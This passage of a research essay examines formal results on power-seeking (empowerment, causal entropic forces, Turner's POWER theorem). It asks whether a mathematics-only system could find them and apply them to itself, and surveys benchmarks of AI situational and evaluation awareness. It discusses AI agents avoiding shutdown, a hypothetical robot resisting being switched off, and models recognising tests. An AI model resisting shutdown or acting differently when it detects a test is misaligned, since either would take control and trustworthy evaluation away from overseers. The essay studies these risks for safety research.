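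The paper summarises its advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." It also suggests that anyone who doesn't know what to do should generally seek status, power, money and control. Omohundro published nearly the same claim about resources three years later, in 2008, but Klyubin and colleagues offered it as a useful design principle, without a warning. They also noted that if all actions have the same effect once an agent is dead, its empowerment drops to zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their review of the field, *Empowerment*, therefore say that agents that maximise empowerment have a natural drive to avoid death.

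The researchers proposed empowerment as a hypothesis about useful behaviour, and Salge and colleagues say that the work so far is not a conclusive argument for it. Nor does this work prove that most goals favour empowerment. An agent designed to maximise empowerment avoids death because death reduces empowerment to zero. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, agents avoid shutdown while maximising rewards that need not be related to staying on.

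The measures can also disagree. Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look. Imagine an agent in a hall that must enter one of two rooms, return to the hall, and repeat this forever. After an odd number of steps it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it can only be in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore does not converge as the horizon grows. With uniformly distributed rewards, however, POWER in the hall approaches 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

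Their other objection is that counting final states ignores what happens on the way. Suppose an agent passes through one of two black states and ends in one of two red states. In one environment, each black state leads only to the red state on its own side. In another, the agent can go from either black state to either red one. The agent can reach the same number of states after any given number of steps in both environments, so its empowerment is the same. But if one black state and the red state on the opposite side each carry a reward, the agent can collect both only in the second environment. POWER is higher there for most distributions of reward.

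Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring influence over whole paths might fix this. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a definition of this kind, which would give 1 bit in the first environment and 2 bits in the second. They compare it with a measure based on the probability that a person would achieve each of a set of possible goals if they tried. This second measure sets a minimum for empowerment, since someone who can reliably achieve many different goals must have a lot of influence.

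The reverse does not hold. A control panel that can set a lamp to any of 1,000 colours gives its user almost 10 bits of empowerment, but it is useless to someone who wants food or water. A panel with one button for food and one for water gives only 1 bit but serves both goals. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. So "keep your options open" can favour different states depending on which options count.

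### A force towards more futures

In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a physical version. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies their principle to groups of agents, describes a "causal entropic force" that drives a system towards nearby states from which more future paths are available. The entropy of the paths that begin at a state *x* is

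S(x) = −Σ p(path | x) log p(path | x),

and the force points in the direction in which S rises fastest. If all the paths are equally probable, S is simply the logarithm of their number. Wissner-Gross and Freer reported that simulated systems driven by this force balanced a pole, used tools and cooperated.

But path entropy can be high without any control. A leaf in a gusty wind has many possible paths and cannot choose among them. Empowerment excludes this kind of variety because it counts only the differences that an agent's actions can reliably produce.

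Researchers also dispute whether the force exists in the simplest examples. In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) proves that in discrete time, if the random noise is the same in every state, path entropy is too, so it does not rise in any direction. For example, a particle that moves left or right at each step according to a coin toss has 2ᵀ equally likely paths of T steps, wherever it starts. Kappen argues that the examples in the original paper have noise of this kind, and that adding walls that reflect the particle elastically makes no difference. In continuous time, the entropy is not well defined without a further choice that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify.

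Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool use and cooperation, but not the pole balancing or the particle in a box. Walls that absorb the particle could also create a force, because they end some paths early. An absorbing wall acts much like the off state in a Markov decision process, so the preference for open futures returns once the model includes an irreversible loss. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, calls the original claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

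Salge and colleagues thought the causal entropic force might be a simple physical forerunner of empowerment, but only if someone could derive a certain principle of thermodynamics from more basic ones, and attempts to do so had failed. Causal entropic forces are therefore weak evidence that the idea follows from physics.

### How separate the discoveries were

Ramsey's note remained unpublished for decades, and Torsell describes Hosiasson's paper as neglected, so at least three people probably discovered the theorem about free evidence separately. The reference lists of later papers suggest further gaps between fields. Fisher cites neither Good nor Blackwell, although he interprets option value as a value of information. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues draw on information theory, biology and the psychology of perception but cite no economics. Turner and colleagues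 do not cite Good, Blackwell, Arrow and Fisher, or Kreps, although POWER closely resembles Kreps's formula.

Other discoveries were clearly connected. Othello partly inspired empowerment, and Turner and colleagues knew about empowerment, turnpike theory and the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. Nehring (1999) gave a simple new proof of Kreps's theorem, a result he already knew. A missing citation is also weak evidence of independence, because expected utility is standard in economics, statistics and AI, and researchers can absorb an idea from a course or a colleague without remembering the source. The list of names therefore overstates the number of independent discoveries, though there was still more than one.

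This record suggests that the second inequality is easy to find. Its proof needs only the definitions of a maximum and an expected value, and people who modeled a choice made after an uncertain event tended to come across it. A system able to prove hard theorems could easily prove it.

The full claim about most goals took much longer. Markov decision processes date from the 1950s, and the swapping argument needs no later mathematics, but Turner and colleagues published it only after Omohundro and Bostrom had argued informally for years that machines would seek power. The delay suggests that the hard part was thinking of the question. Turner began his doctoral research with a different practical worry, that an AI agent might do incidental damage while carrying out a task. His first remedy was to penalise an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, and he studied the incentive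 to gain power in the course of that work.

This history also covers only the fields in which someone found a version of the result. Nobody has counted the fields in which people had the necessary mathematics and never noticed the result. The discoverers had help that a mathematics-only system would lack. They already knew what a decision was, and they wanted to know whether to develop land, why to collect evidence or how a robot should behave. Othello comes closest to a discovery inside a purely formal world, because its rules refer to nothing beyond the board, but the people who discovered mobility were trying to win and knew which colour they were playing.

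## Whether a system trained only on mathematics could find these results

The Othello players who discovered mobility had a board and a wish to win as well as the rules, while a system trained only on mathematics might have only the rules. Whether the rules are enough depends on what counts as "deriving" the theorem about most goals. The people who first derived it chose the question, worked out the definitions, proved the statement, and understood the symbols as describing agents. A machine could do some of these things without the others.

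### Proving the statement

The central argument of the 2021 paper can be stated without mentioning agents. Take two finite sets, A and B, whose members are lists of *n* numbers. Suppose that some exchange of positions in pairs, such as swapping the first entry with the second, turns every list in A into a list in B. For any list *r*, let

A(r) = max a · r,

where the maximum is over the lists *a* in A, and a · r means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Define B(r) in the same way. Then, among all the rearrangements of *r*, at least as many make B(r) larger than A(r) as make A(r) larger than B(r).

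If A contains the visit distributions available on the left, B contains those available on the right, and *r* is the reward function, this means that right wins or ties the vote in every orbit. The proof uses the same chain of three inequalities as before.

This is a small exercise by the standards of 2026. In February, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported on Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that drafts, checks and revises proofs. Aletheia attempted 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four autonomously. Most of the problems it solved were quite elementary.

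Much harder results followed within months. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. They include the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, which settled a central question in group theory. The computation for finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. The model then wrote a version of each argument in Lean for a computer to check.

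On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages to prove that the flow can become infinitely fast at a point. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November.

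OpenAI's October 6 release gives a better idea of how often such attempts succeed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Most of the results were general arguments, as a proof of the theorem about rearrangements would have to be, and only 21% were counterexamples. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells.

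In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. One paper in the October release is 199 pages long, while the theorem about rearrangements can be proved in a few lines. Current AI systems could almost certainly prove the theorem if someone stated it.

But these are general models trained on human text, and their proofs draw on that text. Both teams racing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem relied on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Aletheia relies heavily on web search, and Feng and colleagues found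 that without it the model often invented references.

A system trained only on mathematics could also learn from human mathematics papers, once someone had removed everything else. The 2026 record therefore shows that machines could find the proof, but not how well a machine would do without the rest of human writing or whether it would look for this theorem.

### Systems that began with axioms

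A few systems have come much closer to being mathematics-only. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a language model that starts with random weights and no prior training. Its designers give it the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, along with a procedure that prevents it from writing ill-formed statements. In each of five rounds, Minimo proposes 200 conjectures, searches for proofs and trains on the outcome. The training steers it towards conjectures that it can prove but that are hard for it.

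Early on, Minimo proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, since many are false. It can still learn from a failed search. An attempt to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 may instead prove that 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then trains on that statement as if it had been the target. When Poesia and colleagues removed this step, the system drifted towards easy conjectures.

Minimo improved at proving theorems that people had chosen and that were not in its training. The test included 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on *m*. In group theory, its longest proofs grew from four steps to nine.

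Minimo's conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. In the last round, the group theory statement with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where *e* is the element that leaves everything unchanged. The statement is true but uninteresting. Poesia and colleagues attribute the problem to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't store a lemma or introduce a definition, so it starts every proof from the axioms.

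AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, shows that training without human examples can produce a strong prover in a narrow field. Its designers used the axioms of geometry and a specialised solver to generate hundreds of millions of problems with solutions. After training only on these, it was highly effective at solving olympiad-level geometry problems. Two other systems that Poesia and colleagues mention, TacticZero and rlCoP, learned to prove theorems by trial and error, but on problems written by people.

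Neither Minimo nor AlphaGeometry could state the theorem about rearrangements, because their formal languages lack the necessary objects. A large model trained on a library of formal mathematics would have them. Such libraries used to be small. In 2024, a collection of formal proofs from five proof assistants came to about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of public Python code. AI is easing the shortage. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) mentions that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. However, a system trained on such proofs would inherit choices of names and lemmas from a model that was also trained on non-mathematical text.

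### Where the definitions would come from

Programs have invented definitions since the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM arrived at the idea of a prime number and conjectured that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes. It evaluated its conjectures using rules Lenat had given it and the examples it had tried, but did not attempt to prove them.

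FERMAT, a more recent system by Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, has nine rules for making new definitions from old ones. Three of them are enough to get from multiplication to prime numbers:

1. Start with the relation x × z = y. The rule "Exists" turns it into "there is some *z* such that x × z = y", which means that *x* divides *y*.
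2. The rule "Size" counts how many values of *x* satisfy this for a given *y*, which gives the number of divisors of *y*.
3. The rule "Specialize" fixes that number at 2, and the numbers that remain are the primes.

Reaching the definition of a Markov decision process this way would take much longer. FERMAT would need probabilities, functions from states to actions, infinite discounted sums and a maximum over all policies, whereas its published experiments cover elementary number theory and finite fields. The required concepts are all standard, but a search that combines definitions blindly is unlikely to put these particular ones together.

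A mathematics-only system may not have to invent anything, because libraries of formal proofs already contain decision theory. Johannes Hölzl formalised Markov decision processes (MDPs) in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz later added discounted rewards and verified several methods of computing optimal policies. In Coq, another proof assistant, the CertRL project proved that two of these methods converge on an optimal policy. Isabelle's archive also has results about auctions and a proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states when an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Lean's main library, Mathlib, covers probability, and defining an MDP takes only a few more lines.

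Someone preparing a training corpus could delete those files, but removing the underlying mathematics would be much harder, because the same objects appear in geometry under other names. Geometers call A(r), defined above, the support function of the set A. For a list *r* of length 1, it measures how far the set extends in the direction of *r*. Its average over all directions is half the set's mean width, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century.

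Suppose the rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The average optimal value of a state is then the mean width of its set of visit distributions, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the number of states. For example, let the standard deviation be 1 and consider a patient agent that cares only about where it ends up:

| End states to choose from | Shape of the set | Average reward per step |
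|---|---|---|
| One | a point | 0 |
| Two | a line segment | about 0.56 |
| Three | a triangle | about 0.85 |

In geometry, a shape is at least as wide on average as any shape inside it, so a triangle is at least as wide on average as any of its sides. The same mathematical fact implies that extra options never reduce average optimal value. A system trained on a standard geometry text could therefore learn a good part of the theory of POWER without reading anything about decisions.

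### Choosing the question

Nearly all true statements are worthless. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example, in which a program takes its latest statements and joins every pair with "and". Ten true statements become about 100, then 10,000, and after five rounds about 10³², all of them true. A system that explores mathematics needs some way to choose which statements to pursue, and designers have tried several:

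| System | What people supplied | What makes a conjecture promising | New definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Elementary concepts and rules of thumb | A high score by those rules, and support from examples | Yes |
| Graffiti | A list of measurable properties of graphs, meaning networks of points and lines | It is simple, likely to generalise, and true of every stored graph | No |
| Minimo | Axioms | The current prover can prove it, but with difficulty | No |
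| FERMAT | Basic concepts, production rules and a list of targets | A high score from a program evolved to rediscover the targets | Yes |

These standards would do little to pick out the theorem about most goals. Minimo favours statements that are hard for it, so a strong version would treat a theorem with such a short proof as trivial. Graffiti looks only at the properties its users choose. FERMAT's scoring programs earn a reward when the search produces a concept on a list of well-known ones. If its designers put MDPs on the list, they would have chosen the question themselves. FERMAT also relies on human text, even though its world is purely symbolic, because a general language model writes its scoring programs.

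Gangloff tried to learn mathematicians' standard from the theorems they single out. In Mathlib, contributors have marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. Using only each theorem's statement, proof and dependencies, a simple statistical model ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same subfield in 78% of pairs. A general language model that saw only the statements did so in 76%. Most of what the statistical model learned was shared among different groups of mathematicians, and it partly carried over to other formal libraries.

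This suggests that a mathematics-only system could learn much of a mathematician's taste from a formal library alone. But the shared standard favours theorems with deep proofs that draw on many subfields and are long relative to the statement. The theorem about rearrangements has a shallow proof hardly longer than its statement, so it would probably score low. Turner's group valued it for what it implied about machines, which none of Gangloff's features measures. Gangloff acknowledges that scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict, which may differ from what interests pure mathematicians.

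The great results of 2026 are also poor evidence that AI can choose questions, because people chose nearly all of the questions. In August, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes so far to problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom had collected the problems on a website, and because Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Even Aletheia's most independent paper, whose mathematical content came entirely from the AI, answered a question that had arisen in Feng's research.

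Whether a system finds a result can depend as much on which problems it tries as on its ability. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI had tried other major problems without success before it announced its ten results. Alpöge then gave the ten solved problems to Claude Fable, a competing company's model, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Claude Fable had been able to solve those five before the announcement, but nobody had given them to it. Similarly, a system trained only on mathematics could be able to prove that most goals favour keeping options open and still never do so.

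Models can find a pattern once people have shown them where one might be. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how physicists identified a problem and the conditions worth studying, then worked out the first few cases of a formula for colliding particles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then guessed the general formula. The same article covers First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, whose creators say that most of modern research is finding out what the question is.

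In April 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where it searches a space that people have defined. Gangloff wrote in November that models still worked towards fixed objectives and did not yet explore mathematics freely. Models had produced many proofs in the months between, so they had evidently improved less at choosing what to prove than at proving it.

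Barkeshli and colleagues leave open whether a machine could learn from mathematics alone which theorems to pursue. One possibility is that important theorems stand out by their position in the network of proofs, for instance because they shorten many other proofs, so a machine could find them by studying the network. The other possibility is that people find certain mathematics interesting because of their evolution and their life in the physical world, in which case an AI would have to understand people first. The power theorem fits the second possibility better, since no one stated it until people had begun to worry about machines.

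There are two ways around the difficulty. A system might prove the theorem as a lemma while working on something else, such as the widths of convex shapes, without identifying it as important. Or a user might ask about it, in which case a person would have chosen the question. If a company can pose 4,000 questions to a model in one project, some of them could easily be about decision processes.

### Tests of rediscovery

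Researchers could learn more by withholding a known idea from a system and testing whether it rediscovers the idea. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of this test, which *The Free Press Journal* described in October 2026. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

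If a system trained only on text up to 1911 derived general relativity, that would be strong evidence that a machine can invent deep definitions, but weaker evidence that it can choose which question to ask. Einstein published a paper in 1911 on how gravity should bend light, so the training text would contain the problem and some first steps. A corpus of pure mathematics contains no comparable hint that anyone should ask what most goals have in common.

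Some language models are trained only on old text. Researchers at the University of Zurich, for example, trained the Ranke-4B models on text from before certain dates, the earliest of which is 1913. Unlike a system trained only on mathematics, such a model can still learn a great deal about ambition, money and death from nineteenth-century novels and newspapers. If it concluded that power serves most goals, it might be repeating what those texts said about people.

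Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training models on formal mathematics together with the date of each result, to help predict where the subject will go next. For a closer test, researchers could use the same data to train a system on the mathematics of 1950, before anyone had defined a Markov decision process (MDP), and compare how it does when given the statement of the theorem, only the definitions, or neither. Proving the theorem when given its statement would be unsurprising. Finding it from the definitions alone would show that the system could pick this theorem out from the many others about MDPs. Given neither, the system would have to define something like an MDP unprompted.

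The examiners would have to be careful with rewards as well as data. FERMAT's experiments are rediscovery tests of a kind, but the search gets feedback through its score whenever it finds a concept on the list. Over many rounds, this feedback gives the system information about which ideas people value. A system that received it might find MDPs without any judgment of its own about what matters.

### Reading the symbols as being about agents

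A mathematics-only system trained on a formal library of decision theory would learn how names such as "policy" and "reward" are used in definitions and proofs, but not what they mean to people. In the library, "reward" is only the name of a function that assigns numbers to states, and it doesn't appear alongside wages, dogs and prizes as it does in ordinary text.

Removing such names is easy, since no proof depends on them. Gangloff hid the names of theorems from the language models, which might otherwise have recognized a theorem's importance from its famous name. A company could do the same to a whole training corpus, though people would then find the system's output somewhat harder to read.

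The system could still form an abstract idea of an agent. Many parts of mathematics involve a set of options, a rule for scoring them and a procedure that picks the option with the highest score. A system that compresses what it learns might well form a single concept of this pattern and recognize games, auctions and decision processes as examples. It would learn from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem which preferences fit the pattern. The system would then understand agents as mathematical objects, which requires no knowledge of the physical world.

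Even if a system trained only on mathematics proved these results, it would not follow that anything outside mathematics fits them. A geometer can prove that a triangle's mean width is greater than that of any of its sides and learn nothing about whether machines resist shutdown. The proof is equally valid whether it is read as being about triangles or about machines, so the system can't learn from it that the second reading concerns things that exist.

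Tsoukalas and colleagues describe FERMAT's search as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the state is the collection of definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, and each new definition or attempted proof is an action. A theorem about MDPs could therefore apply to FERMAT itself. But that description is in their paper and in the program that runs the search, not in the collection that FERMAT explores.

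## How a system would learn that a theorem applies to itself

Suppose someone copied the description of FERMAT as a decision process into the definitions that FERMAT explores. The program could then prove theorems about that process, but it could not tell that the process was its own. Two philosophy papers from 1979, building on Hector-Neri Castañeda's work from the 1960s, give examples of how this kind of ignorance can persist no matter how much ordinary knowledge someone has.

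### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter. He was looking for the shopper with the torn sack, to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped when he came to believe something he would have expressed as "I am making a mess". He argues that no other way of referring to himself can replace "I" in this explanation. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. With a longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the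 Mississippi", he would likewise have to believe that he was the person described. The description might not even fit him, since he could have forgotten that he had shaved.

Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about where they are. Likewise, accepting every theorem in a library doesn't settle where the reader is.

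Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis concludes that they lack a kind of knowledge that isn't knowledge of propositions. A god who gained it would ascribe a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

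A system that knew only mathematics would know much less than the gods do. Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A theorem is true in every possible world, so on this account learning one rules out no worlds. (Lewis knows that this makes ignorance of mathematics hard to explain, and he sets the problem aside.) A system could therefore know every theorem without knowing which world it was in, let alone where it was in that world.

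Lewis also explains how someone can escape this predicament. He borrows Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. These books can help Lingens only because he also perceives his surroundings. Suppose he learns from them that exactly one person is in surroundings like the ones he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on the sixth floor. He can then work out who and where he is. A system with a complete theory of agents would likewise need some input of its own to match against the theory.

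### Can an agent act without knowing which agent it is?

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that agents need first-person beliefs to act. In their example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation includes his belief that he is François. Cappelen and Dever think it can be enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if he ducks. In one of their models, each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and it acts on the intentions that match something in the inventory and not on any others.

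They don't think the case of the two gods is special either. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of their earlier book, *The Inessential Indexical*, quotes them calling the case "just another instance of Frege's puzzle". The puzzle is how someone can know the evening star well and still be surprised to learn that it is the morning star.

Cappelen and Dever's most useful example for AI is Robbie, an imaginary robot that uses cameras and GPS signals to keep a map of the world. Robbie appears on the map as one object among many, labeled R. To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R and runs the motors until R reaches it. They then add a set of target maps, and Robbie acts to make the world resemble them, though it never has any information about which object on the map it is.

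Robbie succeeds because its programmers connected the label to the right motors. If they had wired the same program to a second robot's wheels, Robbie would stand still while the other robot drove away. So even if Cappelen and Dever are right that no special belief is necessary, something must connect the information to the system's own actions, as the belief did for Perry in the supermarket. A proof about decision processes doesn't provide that connection.

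The example also shows that a machine could protect itself without knowing what it is. If one of the target maps showed R switched on, Robbie might resist anyone who tried to switch R off. Self-location matters when nobody has built in the connection between a general truth and the system's own choices, so the system has to work it out.

Philosophers still disagree about whether action requires thoughts about oneself. The reviewer accepts that many actions don't, but objects that deliberation does. Someone who weighs up alternatives and decides to play tennis intends to play it herself, and it would be strange for her to intend to perform another person's action. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some in his original sense of the term. For a system that has only a theorem, either view leads to much the same practical result, because the system has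 neither the belief about itself nor the wiring that could take its place.

### What a system would have to identify

The theorems of Turner and colleagues take self-location for granted. An agent in their models always knows which state it is in, and it could not follow a policy otherwise. To apply the theorems to itself, a program that writes proofs on a company's server would have to fill in at least five things:

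| What it must identify | What the theorem contains | What the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Its states | A finite set | Conditions of the server, the queue of problems and the people in charge |
| Its actions | Another finite set | The symbols it can output |
| The transitions | Any rule that gives the required structure | A valid proof brings another problem, and repeated failure leads the company to replace the program |
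| What it is optimising | All the rearrangements of a reward function | Whatever goal training produced, if it produced one |
| Shutdown | A state that leads only to itself | An operator stops the program for good |

The theorem concerns every decision process with a certain structure, and none of the answers in the last column follows from it alone. To use the theorem to decide what to do, the system also needs the premise that its own situation has this structure and that it is now in a particular state. A general statement about decision processes does not imply that premise.

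The same program can also fit more than one model. In one, the states are unfinished proofs, each action adds a line, and a finished proof is a state that leads only to itself. In another, the states include the server and its operators, and the state that leads only to itself is shutdown. If both models have the required structure, most reward functions favour staying out of the final state in each. In the first model this means never finishing the proof, so a system that confused the two models would treat finishing a proof as if it were shutdown.

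Even an accurate model doesn't specify which state the system is currently in. Suppose the system learns that it is the agent in the earlier model with a corridor and two rooms, and also learns the rewards. At the start it can still stop, but in the corridor it can only choose a room. The model is the same in both cases, so the system can't use it to find out whether stopping is still possible.

### What follows from the axioms

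The existence of the physical world does not follow from the axioms of arithmetic, which state, for example, that zero is a number and that every number has a successor. If the existence of computers followed from these axioms, arithmetic would have to be false in any world without computers. More computing power would not change this, since a longer proof from the same axioms is still a proof about numbers. Some people who discuss AI safety take this to mean that a system trained only on mathematics could never find the missing premises.

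Arithmetic can include a description of the system. Mathematicians can encode every computer program as a number, including the one the system runs. But nothing in arithmetic shows which of these infinitely many programs that is. Lewis jokes similarly that the Stanford library seems to have plenty of books but no map with a dot marking the map's own location.

However, the argument covers only what a system can deduce, and training exposes a system to more than axioms. Even Minimo, which began with only axioms, trained in rounds of 200 conjectures, a number that someone chose and that has no special place in the axioms of logic or group theory.

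### What a set of problems gives away

A learner can treat the way people choose, order and write its problems as evidence about where the problems come from. Each of these choices is more likely under some hypotheses about the source than under others. A Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a probability, then raises the probability of those that made the data likely. If it were powerful enough, and its hypotheses included physical worlds, it might infer that something outside mathematics was setting the problems.

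*Taken out of context* (2023) describes how a language model might reach a similar conclusion. The model's training text comes from a small fraction of the places and times in which people have used language. This skew would make sense if the system reading the text were a certain kind of language model.

Suppose a system receives ten problems, each needing a longer proof than the one before. Ten problems in random order would come out this way only once in 10! = 3,628,800 times. If the source sorts its problems by difficulty half of the time, this order is about 1.8 million times as likely as it is by chance. A learner that had given sorting a probability of one in a thousand, and chance the rest, would now favour sorting by about 1,800 to 1. The order is strong evidence of sorting, but it gives no reason to prefer a teacher to a program, because a simple program that sorts statements by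 the length of their proofs would produce the same order.

Suppose every search stops after 4,096 steps, whether or not it has found a proof. 4,096 is a power of two. Only 13 of the whole numbers from 1 to 4,096 are, so a limit picked at random from that range would be a power of two about once in 315 times. This gives the learner some reason to suspect that the source uses binary, as digital computers do. But the learner can't tell whether the limit saves somebody money or is just a rule, or whether anything besides the search ends at that point.

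Notation also gives clues about the source of the problems, since no theorem requires anyone to write numbers in base ten or to call an unknown *x*. If half of the problems use one symbol for a binomial coefficient and half use another, and the two halves also favour different topics, the learner could suspect that there are two sources. It could also notice a preference for base ten, but it couldn't conclude that the source has ten fingers if it had never heard of hands.

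From all this, the system might believe that something selects problems, sorts them, writes in base ten, counts in base two and limits each search. It can begin to predict the transitions, because it can expect a harder problem next. It still doesn't know that there is a server or an off switch, and it can't tell which of its outputs, if any, would make an operator keep it running. More data might narrow the possibilities further, and nobody has shown how far a much stronger learner could narrow them.

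Real systems may also fail to draw inferences that an ideal learner would draw. Training strengthens whatever helps a network with its task, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who asked for it. A prover therefore has less to gain from modelling the source of its problems than a language model has from modelling the source of its text, since the next word of a letter depends on who is writing. A prover with a limited search could still benefit from knowing what its problems are usually like, just as students give up on messy approaches early because they know that exam questions usually have neat answers. But statistics about past problems might be enough for this, without any theory of who wrote them. A system that starts each problem afresh also can't observe the order of the problems, although training may leave traces of that order in the network.

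General-purpose models already infer a question's source from its style. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model inferred that a question came from a test because the question was so specific.

### Measurements of self-knowledge in language models

Researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's ability to obtain and use information about itself and its circumstances. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that the concept rests on a distinction between third-party and first-party understanding, much like the one in Perry's supermarket example. A model can know how companies test language models without recognising that it is taking such a test now.

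Rudolf Laine and colleagues published an early benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models must report facts about themselves, recognise their own writing, distinguish tests from real use, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to answer in German if you are an AI and in English if you are not. This directly tests a locating belief, because a reader could know everything about AI and still not know which language to use. Models with situational awareness answer in German. When researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to describe its situation, it inferred that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, which the prompt had not mentioned.

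*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that none of the dataset's tasks requires a model to simulate its own execution. A prover might need some ability of this kind to predict how its next output would affect its own future.

Later work has concentrated on whether models can recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some cues that marked a test, including technical terms from testing, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal conversation.

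Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 newer transcripts and twelve models. They had found that a question can work well for one model and badly for another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). The twelve models did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

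These scores need careful interpretation, partly because models also respond to who wrote the transcript. In a separate experiment with six models, all of the judges rated one Claude model's transcripts the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues ask directly whether a transcript is a test, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and they assume that the models answer honestly. Classifying a transcript is also a third-party judgment, which a model could make about a conversation that didn't involve it.

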